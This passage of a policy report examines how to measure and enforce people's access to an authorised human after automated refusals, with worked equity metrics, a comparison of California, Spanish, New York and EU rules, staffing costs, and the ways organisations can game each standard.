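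The simplest comparison is the gap between the 8% of the worst-served group who are heard in time and the 23% of the others, which is 15 percentage points. The gap is the same whether the office counts successes or failures, but the ratio changes. For successes, the ratio is 8 ÷ 23, or 0.35, so people in the worst-served group are about a third as likely to be heard in time. For failures, it is 92 ÷ 77, or about 1.2, so an office that wanted to look fair could truthfully report that the worst-served group is only about 20% more likely to miss out.

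The level is the worst-served group's rate, 8%. Unlike the gap or the ratio, it shows how badly that group is served.

A low percentile can be calculated without dividing people into groups, but it is of little use for individuals, because each person either was heard in time or was not. If 20% of people were heard in time, every percentile below the 80th is zero. It works better for comparing offices. A ministry with 50 offices could report the fifth-lowest access rate, which is roughly the 10th percentile. A bad month at one small office would hardly affect that figure, but the four worst offices could all get worse without changing it.

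The table shows how the measures respond to four changes the office might make.

| Change | Worst-served group | Everyone else | Average | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 23% | 20% | 15 points | 0.35 |
| Cut the service for everyone else | 8% | 8% | 8% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| Improve it only for everyone else | 8% | 33% | 28% | 25 points | 0.24 |
| Improve it only for the worst-served group | 20% | 23% | 22% | 3 points | 0.87 |
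| Improve it for all | 24% | 60% | 53% | 36 points | 0.40 |

Cutting the service for everyone else to the level of the worst-served group brings the gap to zero and the ratio to one, but sixty fewer people get a timely hearing and nobody in the worst-served group gains anything. Philosophers call this levelling down. Improving the service for everyone triples the worst-served group's access but more than doubles the gap. An office with a target only for the gap would have a reason to choose the cut.

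The level also has a weakness. It is 8% in each of the first three rows, so it would not show whether the office had cut or improved the service for 400 people. The office therefore needs to publish the level together with the average, the gap, and the number of people in each group.

Improving access for the worst-served group need not make service much worse for everyone else. When Aldridge and colleagues tested software for sorting New York building complaints, rewarding it for even coverage across areas slowed it by 4% to 7%. The trade-off might be larger elsewhere, such as in a benefits office that had to hire interpreters.

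### Social burden

Levelling down also happens in software. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, tested a standard method for making software accept the same share of qualified people from each group. In a well-known set of records on American adults, the method reduced the gap between men and women to zero because the software accepted practically nobody of either sex, though it was still 80% accurate.

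Barrainkua and colleagues study recourse, which means the changes a refused person could make to win approval, such as earning more or staying longer in a job. Other researchers often compare the average cost of these changes for refused people in each group. That leaves out how often the software refuses each group, and whether it was right to. The measure that Barrainkua and colleagues prefer is social burden:

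social burden = share of qualified people whom the software refuses × average cost of recourse for those people

Suppose the software refuses 20% of qualified people in one group and 5% in another, and recourse takes each refused person 10 units of effort. The effort per refused person is the same in both groups, but the average burden per qualified person is 2 units in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The worst-case social burden is the highest average for any group, here 2 units.

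Effective access can hide a similar difference because it covers only people in need. Suppose the office's 100 wrong refusals in the worst-served group come from 500 eligible applicants, and the other 400 come from 8,000. Then 92 of the 500 eligible applicants in the worst-served group (18.4%) are wrongly refused and get no timely hearing, compared with 308 of the 8,000 others (3.9%). Once wrongly refused, people in the worst-served group are about a third as likely as others to be heard in time, but eligible applicants in that group are nearly five times as likely to be wrongly refused and go without a timely hearing.

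Barrainkua and colleagues also propose reducing the burden by retraining the software repeatedly, giving more weight to qualified people for whom recourse would take the most effort. In one test with groups defined by race, the worst group's burden fell from 4.56 to 3.01, while the gap between groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85. The average burden fell for every group, but someone looking only at the gap would conclude that the retraining had made things worse.

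For measuring access to a human, the main weakness is how the cost is calculated. Barrainkua and colleagues use the mathematical distance between a person's data and the nearest data that the software would accept. This leaves out waiting time, lost wages and rent arrears, and no human appears in the calculation. It also assumes that the refused person knows what to change and can change it. The cleaner's burden would be the distance between the income on her form and one that the software would accept, but she needs someone to look at three payslips, not a different income.

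An office could keep the formula's structure but replace the distance with the number of days eligible people go without money before a correction. It would then have to re-decide a sample of refusals to estimate how many people were eligible. The estimate would still leave out eligible people who never applied.

### Small and overlapping groups

Disadvantages often overlap, so comparing groups by one characteristic at a time can hide people who have several disadvantages. In the same tests, before any retraining, the highest burden was 4.56 when Barrainkua and colleagues defined groups by race, 4.73 when they used sex, and 5.13 when they combined the two.

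The difference can be much larger. Suppose the 500 people in the invented office divide differently, by language and internet access.

| People in need | Number | Heard in time | Effective access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak the official language and have internet | 340 | 75 | 22% |
| Speak little of the official language, have internet | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Speak the official language, no internet | 60 | 12 | 20% |
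| Speak little of the official language, no internet | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |

A report that broke results down only by language would show 13% for the 100 people who speak little of the official language, and one that broke them down only by internet access would also show 13% for the 100 people without it. Neither would show that people with just one of these difficulties do almost as well as everyone else, while almost none of those with both get through. The office might then spend money on translated letters when the people in the bottom row need an interpreter to phone them.

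Combining circumstances soon makes the groups too small to compare, though. Four yes-or-no circumstances produce 16 combinations, which average about 31 people each in an office with 500 people in need. Small groups also make the worst result look worse than it is. Suppose an office has ten groups of 50 people, and everyone has the same 20% chance of being heard in time. In any month, the lowest group will typically show about 11% by luck alone. The office might then spend months on a problem that does not exist, and the figure might recover the following month whatever the office did.

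Pooling a year's cases helps. With 250 people in each group, the lowest figure would typically be about 16%. Before concluding that a group is worst served, the office can also check whether it comes last again in a new period. It should choose the combinations in advance, starting with those that staff or advice organisations already suspect are badly served, because if it searches every combination, it will always find a group that did badly by chance.

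Merging a small group into a larger one avoids the problem of small numbers, but it hides what happens to people in the small group. If a small group's figures could identify someone, the office can publish figures that cover a longer period or give the original figures privately to an independent auditor.

### Missing data and groups defined by circumstance

Many offices do not know their applicants' race, disability or first language, so researchers sometimes use neighbourhood figures instead. Aldridge and colleagues, for example, combined building complaints with census data on income, race and renting, and used local education and language data to estimate how readily residents complain.

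Neighbourhood figures usually understate differences between people. Suppose access is 8% for people without internet and 23% for everyone else. If 40% of people in need have no internet in one district and 10% in another, the districts' access rates would be 17% and 21.5%. The gap between districts would be 4.5 points, although the gap between people with and without internet is 15. An office can still use neighbourhood data to decide where to look, but a small gap between districts does not mean that the gap between people is small.

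A measure should report people who gave no details about themselves as a separate group. This group may include callers whom the phone system cut off before they could give any, and leaving them out would make the service look better than it is. Checking whether Barrainkua and colleagues' retraining method worked requires data on people's race or sex, even though the method itself does not.

An office can also define groups by circumstance, such as having no internet, needing an interpreter, having a disability that makes phone calls hard, or earning an irregular income. It often already has some of this information, for example who applied on paper and who asked for letters in another language. The tax record that triggered the cleaner's refusal may well list more than one employer, so the office could count her among people with several jobs without asking her anything.

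Grouping people by circumstance also suggests what to fix. In Los Angeles before the experiment, people in unstable housing missed interviews about as often as people with stable homes, but working households missed them far more often than unemployed ones. A county that grouped applicants only by how poor they seemed could have overlooked those who were at work when the caseworker called.

The office has to define each group by facts that existed before anyone asked for help. If it defined a group as people who called more than five times, it would be sorting people by how hard it was for them to get through, so the group would have poor access partly by definition.

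Figures still need to be broken down by race and sex, because an office that recorded only practical obstacles could miss discrimination. In Indiana, the people who left food aid in the automated counties were 3.5% more likely to be non-white than expected from the comparison with other counties, which a breakdown by internet access might not have shown.

### The worst off, or enough for everyone

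The case for judging a service by its worst-served group draws on the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He argued that they would accept inequalities in income and power only if these worked to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Someone who did not know whether she would be the cleaner or an applicant with savings and an accountant would have reason to want the office to raise the 8% first. Barrainkua and colleagues describe their worst-group measure as Rawlsian for this reason. But Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and the group that fares worst at one office may be well off in other ways. Applying the principle strictly to the office would also mean raising the worst-served group's access from 8% to 9% rather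 than everyone else's from 23% to 60%, so one more person would get a timely hearing instead of 148.

Sufficientarians judge a distribution by whether people have enough, not by how they compare with others. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the case in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). For someone wrongly refused, enough could reasonably mean a hearing before the harm happens. By that standard the office is failing 400 people, 92 in the worst-served group and 308 outside it. A higher average in her own group doesn't help someone who loses her home. Suppose one more reviewer could hear either 10 more people from the worst-served group or 30 more of the others. A sufficientarian who simply counts people would choose the 30, while a Rawlsian would choose the 10. But counting people favours whoever is easiest to reach, so people without internet or a common language may be passed over month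 after month. A sufficientarian can avoid this by giving more weight to people who are further from having enough, so that a tenant facing eviction comes before someone owed a small back payment.

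## Where should the minimum be set, and what happens when it is breached?

A floor is a minimum level of access that an organisation must maintain regardless of its averages, with a stated consequence for breaching it. Governments have begun to set minimum standards for reaching a person, and some of them measure the minutes until somebody picks up. To protect the cleaner, a floor would have to be based on the day her rent is due.

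### California's 15 minutes

California's AB 1609, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Customers must be able to ask for a person through an ordinary command or menu choice. The company must then make a "good faith effort" to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. After that, it must try to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

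Customers cannot sue under the law itself, though National Law Review points out that they might cite a violation in a claim under the state's unfair-competition law.

In January 2026 the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author, originally announced a maximum wait of five minutes. A March version also capped total hold time at ten minutes. In April, lawmakers raised these limits to 15 minutes and an hour and added the good-faith test, which California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) credits with "significantly reducing the compliance burden". Under the final text, a company passes that test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable" standards designed to achieve compliance. A company could therefore keep many customers waiting longer than 15 minutes without breaking the law, provided its plan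 was reasonable. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter opposing the bill from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, had proposed similar wording for the test.

Neither committee analysis of the bill links the 15-minute limit to any harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or more, so many customers may hang up before 15 minutes are up.

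The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support, whether or not that person can change anything. It would entitle a customer like Amy Pollick, whose PayPal account was emptied by hackers, to reach someone quickly, but that person could be a help-desk worker reading from a script. It would not help the cleaner, because it covers only private businesses. It also exempts hospitals' communications about care and payment, including prior authorisation, and all services that customers use for free.

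### Spain's three minutes

Spain's Ley 10/2025 (BOE, 2025) covers essential services such as energy, water and transport, as well as large companies in other sectors. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. The law also applies to the central government, but it defines a customer as someone with a purchase, a contract or a personal offer, so it may not cover people applying for a benefit.

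A company may not rely on answering machines or bots alone. Customers can ask for a person at any point, and the company must ensure that 95% of these requests "sean atendidas, de media, en un plazo inferior a tres minutos" (are attended to, on average, in under three minutes). The same standard applies to answering calls. A company also may not cut off a caller because the wait is long. Missouri's call centre did this tens of thousands of times a month.

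The words "on average" make the standard ambiguous. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person. Seventy wait one minute, 25 wait eight minutes and five wait an hour. The average wait of the fastest 95 is

(70 × 1 + 25 × 8) ÷ 95 = 2.8 minutes

A company could argue that it meets the standard even if 30 of 100 requests wait longer than three minutes. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Los servicios de atención al cliente* (2026), interprets "on average" as applying to the 95%, so 95% of requests must meet the limit over a period. This reading is stricter, but a company with steady demand could still comply over a year by answering every request in time for 11 months and only 40% in the twelfth.

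Customers who are unhappy with the first person they reach can ask for a supervisor, who must take over during the same contact or call back the same working day. The law does not require the supervisor to be able to change the outcome, but a supervisor is more likely to have that power. Companies must also answer complaints within 15 working days, or five days for billing disputes, give specific reasons for a refusal, and pay an accredited auditor to check their published figures. California's law does not require companies to record or publish waiting times.

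### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that sets no time limit in minutes. Companies that use automated customer service would have to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner", according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026).

Under New York City's proposed rules, a company would have to let customers transfer to a person in a single step, such as pressing a button. According to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026), customers would not have to justify the request or go through further menus. If nobody is available, or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could instead explain how to get help from a person, for example by leaving a message and being told when to expect a reply. According to National Law Review's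 *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*, a company offering neither route would be presumed to have deceived its customers, though it could try to rebut this. Companies would have to keep records of these contacts for at least three years. Fines would rise from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for a third within two years.

Like California's law, the rule would be satisfied when a customer reaches any person, even one who cannot change the decision. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questions whether representatives who follow scripts or lack authority will solve customers' problems.

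The proposal is not yet in force. The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) lists 18 December 2026 as both the comment deadline and the date of the public hearing, but National Law Review lists the hearing for 19 November.

### Rights to a human review

European rules on automated decisions come closer to requiring an authorised human, but their deadlines are much longer or missing. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that software makes alone. When an organisation makes such a decision under a contract or with a person's consent, that person can have a human intervene, give their side and contest the outcome. Public bodies usually rely on a national law instead, which must contain its own suitable safeguards. Article 12 gives organisations a month to tell people what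 they have done about a request, by which time the cleaner's rent would be three weeks late, and up to two more months for complex cases.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. The new articles keep the right to human intervention but set no time limit of their own. Ministers can add to the safeguards by regulation, so they could introduce a time limit.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can complain when an online platform removes their posts or suspends their accounts. Platforms must handle these complaints in a "timely" way, under the supervision of qualified staff and not by software alone. They must also publish the median time they take to decide a complaint and how many decisions they reverse. These figures cover only people who complain, but outsiders can use them to spot a platform that is getting slower.

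The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, protects people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can discuss a decision with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority, and they can request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. Of these laws, the directive most clearly requires a human with authority. But a driver with two weeks' savings could run out of money by the time the answer arrives.

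The European Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative design and other problems for online consumers, with a proposal scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text, so the act does not yet give anyone a right to reach a human.

| Rule | Time limit | Stages of the access chain it covers | Must the person be able to change the outcome? |
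|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | From asking to speaking to any person | No |
| Spain, Ley 10/2025 | Three minutes for 95% of requests; 15 working days for an answer | From asking to speaking to any person, and from complaint to answer | No, but customers can ask for a supervisor |
| New York City (proposed) | None in minutes | From asking to speaking to any person | No |
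| GDPR, Article 22 | One month, or up to three for complex cases | From asking to a human review | Yes, under EU guidance |
| UK, 2025 changes | None in the new articles | From asking to a human review | Yes, under the ICO's draft guidance |
| Digital Services Act | "Timely" | From complaint to decision | Qualified staff must supervise |
| Platform Work Directive | Two weeks | From asking to a human review | Yes |

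All these deadlines start when someone makes a request or complaint, so none covers the 200 people in the hypothetical benefits office who never tried to get a review.

### Working back from the harm

An office can calculate the latest useful day for a person to reach an authorised human. If the harm comes H days after the decision, and the review and any payment take R days, that day is

L = H − R

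If an applicant's savings last 14 days and the review takes five, she must reach an authorised human within nine days. If the refusal letter takes three of those days to arrive, she has six left to find out about the review, free up time and get through.

A single limit does not suit everyone. The cleaner's rent is due in nine days, so if a review takes five days, she has to reach someone within four. Suppose an office surveys 100 people it has refused and finds the following.

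| Days until the harm | People | Latest day to reach an authorised human |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | Day 25 |
| 14 | 30 | Day 9 |
| 9 | 20 | Day 4 |
| 3 | 10 | Too late from the start |

A nine-day limit would be soon enough for 70 of the 100, and a four-day limit for 90. Even a wait of zero days would not help the other ten, because the review itself takes longer than they have. The office would have to pay them provisionally or pause the refusal.

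It could also set different limits, such as four days for people with an urgent deadline and nine for everyone else. To identify the urgent cases, it could ask on the application form when rent is due. Some applicants might exaggerate, but a tenancy agreement or a landlord's letter is easy to check.

The minimum also needs a percentage, because no office will get everyone to a human in time. Suppose the office promises that 90% of people in need in every group will reach an authorised human by their deadline. In a group of 50 people a month, more than five would miss out in about 38% of months by chance, even if the true rate were exactly 90%. If the office counted a breach only when 40 or fewer of the 50 succeeded, it would have a false alarm in about one month in 40. But if the true rate fell to 80%, it would notice in only 56% of months. Pooling several months makes both false alarms and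 missed breaches rarer, but people go without help in the meantime.

### What the floor costs

Suppose the invented office expects 600 contacts a month, 500 from people in need and 100 from others who turn out not to need a review. Each contact takes an authorised employee 30 minutes. An employee has 120 hours a month for this work after leave, training and meetings, and the office plans to use only 85% of those hours so that a busy week does not create a backlog.

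600 × 0.5 ÷ (120 × 0.85) = 2.9 employees

Three employees would be enough. If each costs $6,000 a month, this minimum costs $18,000 a month, or 9% of the $200,000 that the office spends. If the office planned only for the 125 review requests it logs now, it would plan for one employee, who would be overwhelmed once the people who can't get through now were able to.

A limit in minutes costs more, because employees have to be free when the phone rings. Suppose the line is open ten hours a day, 21 days a month. Erlang C, a staffing formula that assumes callers never hang up, gives these results for the same 600 contacts.

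| Standard | Staff on duty at any time | Employees needed | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone within nine days, by appointment | Varies | 3 | $18,000 |
| 90% of callers within 15 minutes | 3 | 5.25 | $31,500 |
| 95% of callers within three minutes | 4 | 7 | $42,000 |

Under the 15-minute standard, staff would spend less than half their time on calls. They could review files between calls, though the IRS struggled to arrange this.

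Large call centres are more efficient because busy and quiet moments even out, so the difference would be smaller for a company with thousands of calls a day. For a small office, though, a limit in minutes could use up money that would otherwise pay for more thorough reviews, and nobody in the table of 100 people would lose a home because a call took 20 minutes to connect. The exception is an office that answers so few calls that the wait on hold stops people from getting through.

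### What happens after a breach

A fine comes long after the harm and usually goes to the government. Its size can also be hard to predict. AB 1609, for example, does not define what counts as a single violation. If a company misses the limit for 1,000 customers without a good-faith effort, a prosecutor who counts each customer could seek almost $10 million, while a prosecutor who treats the whole failure as a single violation could seek $5,000.

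Falling below the minimum can trigger actions that help the people who are waiting. An office would need to choose these actions in advance, because a manager facing a backlog will always have a reason to delay them another month.

The first response is to add staff, and the signal to do so should come before anyone misses a deadline. The three employees can handle at most 720 contacts a month, or about 34 a working day. If 800 arrive each month, the backlog grows by 80 a month. The wait would pass nine calendar days, or about six working days, once the backlog reached about 206 cases, which would take less than three months. A rule that the office must borrow or hire staff when the backlog reaches 100 cases would give it more than a month to act. The rule is of little use if nobody else has the training and authority to decide cases.

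The second is to pause the harm for anyone the office fails to reach in time. The software already has the date of each refusal, so it could continue a person's payments automatically if her deadline passed without a hearing. Spain's law similarly bars a company from suspending a continuing service once the customer has filed a complaint about the reason for the suspension, until it has given her a reasoned answer. There are exceptions for safety and for sectors with their own rules. The customer still has to complain, but filing a complaint is much easier than reaching someone who can settle it.

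Suppose 300 people whose benefit the office declined to renew are still waiting after their deadlines, and the office pays each of them $20 a day for ten more days. That costs $60,000, more than three times the monthly cost of the three employees. If 250 of them were wrongly refused, the office owed them $50,000 anyway, and only $10,000 goes to people who weren't entitled to it. But if the office had been saving money because people gave up, its spending would rise by the full $60,000, which gives it a reason to hire.

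The third option is to return cases to manual handling. Handling all 10,000 applications this way, at half an hour each, would take 49 employees, and the office would probably have to stop deciding anything for weeks. If it refuses 2,000 applicants a month, it could let the software keep approving applications and have ten employees decide only the likely refusals. If most wrong refusals come from income mismatches, and there are 400 mismatches a month, two employees would be enough. Until they started work, undecided applications would pile up, as in Missouri, unless the office paid applicants provisionally.

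### Objections to time limits

The California Chamber of Commerce and the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made the most detailed case against AB 1609. Some of their objections concern earlier drafts, and lawmakers addressed several of them in the final text.

Demand rises and falls, and a fixed limit forces companies to staff for the busiest hours. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, argues in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), submitted when the limit was still five minutes, that companies use chatbots partly to cope with these swings. The staffing table supports its point about cost. Appointments reduce the problem because they move calls from busy hours to quiet ones, and AB 1609 now allows them. The law also excuses failures that a company could not have foreseen or controlled.

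CalChamber also warned that employees would rush. Calls take longer when the employee is new, the caller speaks another language or the case is complicated, and a strict limit gives employees a reason to finish quickly. This objection is stronger than the one about demand. The limits apply only to waiting, but each extra minute with one caller adds to someone else's wait. If the invented office cut its reviews from 30 minutes to 20, it would need two employees instead of three, and its waiting times would not show the difference. People who need an interpreter would probably lose the most. An office with a time limit therefore also has to measure the catch rate and publish how long conversations last, with separate figures for interpreted calls.

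A rushed employee may also hand money to a thief. In one of the Chamber's examples, someone claims to be the executor of a dead customer and asks to transfer a pension, and the company must confirm the death, the caller's identity and their legal authority. Fraudsters have more reason to target an employee who can change an outcome than one who can only explain it. Companies can reduce the risk by separating urgent steps from irreversible ones. An employee can freeze a hacked account or continue a payment on the first call, and transfer money only after checking documents. A time limit should then apply to the first step. AB 1609 does not make this distinction, but its good-faith test leaves companies room to make it.

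The Chamber predicted large new costs that companies would pass on to customers or offset with layoffs, but it did not estimate the total in its letters. Its fear that every company would have to open a telephone line no longer applies, because the final text does not require companies to offer phone support if they had none on 1 January 2027.

InternetWorks, a trade association, feared that companies would replace chatbots with help pages and forums. That fear is partly justified, because the final law's 15-minute limit does not cover email, web forms or voicemail, and a company could move customers to those channels.

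The Reason Foundation proposed judging companies by whether customers get their problems resolved, by a human or by software. That would be closer to what the cleaner needs than a quick answer to her call. But someone has to decide what counts as resolved. Steven Fulop, who heads the Partnership for New York City, a business group, asked how anyone would decide under the city's proposal whether a chatbot had really solved a problem. If companies decide for themselves, they can count people who gave up as resolved cases, much as they count them in containment rates. An outside body could check by re-deciding a sample of cases, but it would still need a time limit for resolving them, because a resolution after the eviction comes too late.

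The Reason Foundation also pointed out that the draft did not require companies to record response times, so a prosecutor would have to rely on complaints. Lawmakers did not add that requirement. Nobody outside a company will know what share of its customers waited longer than 15 minutes unless a prosecutor obtains its records.

### How each number can be gamed

A company can meet the 15-minute limit by having someone with no authority answer quickly and take a message. The clock starts only when a customer asks for a person, so software that fails to recognise the request delays the start. The law requires "commonly understood" commands, but Pollick typed "Yes" four times to a chatbot that had offered her a person.

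Companies could abuse the appointment option too, for example by offering only 10 a.m. the next day to someone who works mornings and recording the offer as compliance. Test callers who ask for an evening appointment would expose this. The law also protects companies that have no telephone service on 1 January 2027, as long as customers can promptly reach a person some other way, so a company that wants to close its phone line has a reason to close it before then.

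Spain's 95% minimum leaves out the 5% who wait longest, and they may all come from the same group. If 25 of the 500 people in need miss out and 20 of them are among the 100 in the worst-served group, that group's rate is 80%, while everyone else's is almost 99%. The law gives older and disabled callers priority on the phone, which helps some of them. Auditors must also accept measurement errors of up to 5%, so a company that actually met the limit for 90.5% of requests could report 95%.

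The Spanish deadline for complaints has a gap that resembles procedural denial. If a complaint is incomplete, the company must give the customer at least ten working days to supply what is missing, and the 15-day limit starts only once the customer has supplied it. If the customer never does, the complaint is legally treated as resolved. A company that is running late could ask for one more document, although it bears the burden of proof if it blames the customer for a delay.

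New York's proposal would let a company offer an alternative when its queue is unreasonably long, so an understaffed company might qualify every day. The city could prevent this by limiting how often a company may use the alternative. European rights to a human review require a reviewer with authority, but a platform can meet its two-week deadline with a reviewer who confirms every decision.

An office can game a minimum based on harm by manipulating the deadline for reaching someone. It could make the deadline later by assuming that everyone has a month's savings, or by listing five-day reviews as taking two days. It could also delay refusals, since the clock starts at the decision, and leave applicants with neither a benefit nor anything to challenge. To prevent this, an outside body should set the assumptions about savings, check the length of reviews against case files, and start the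 clock for undecided applications on the day the decision was due.
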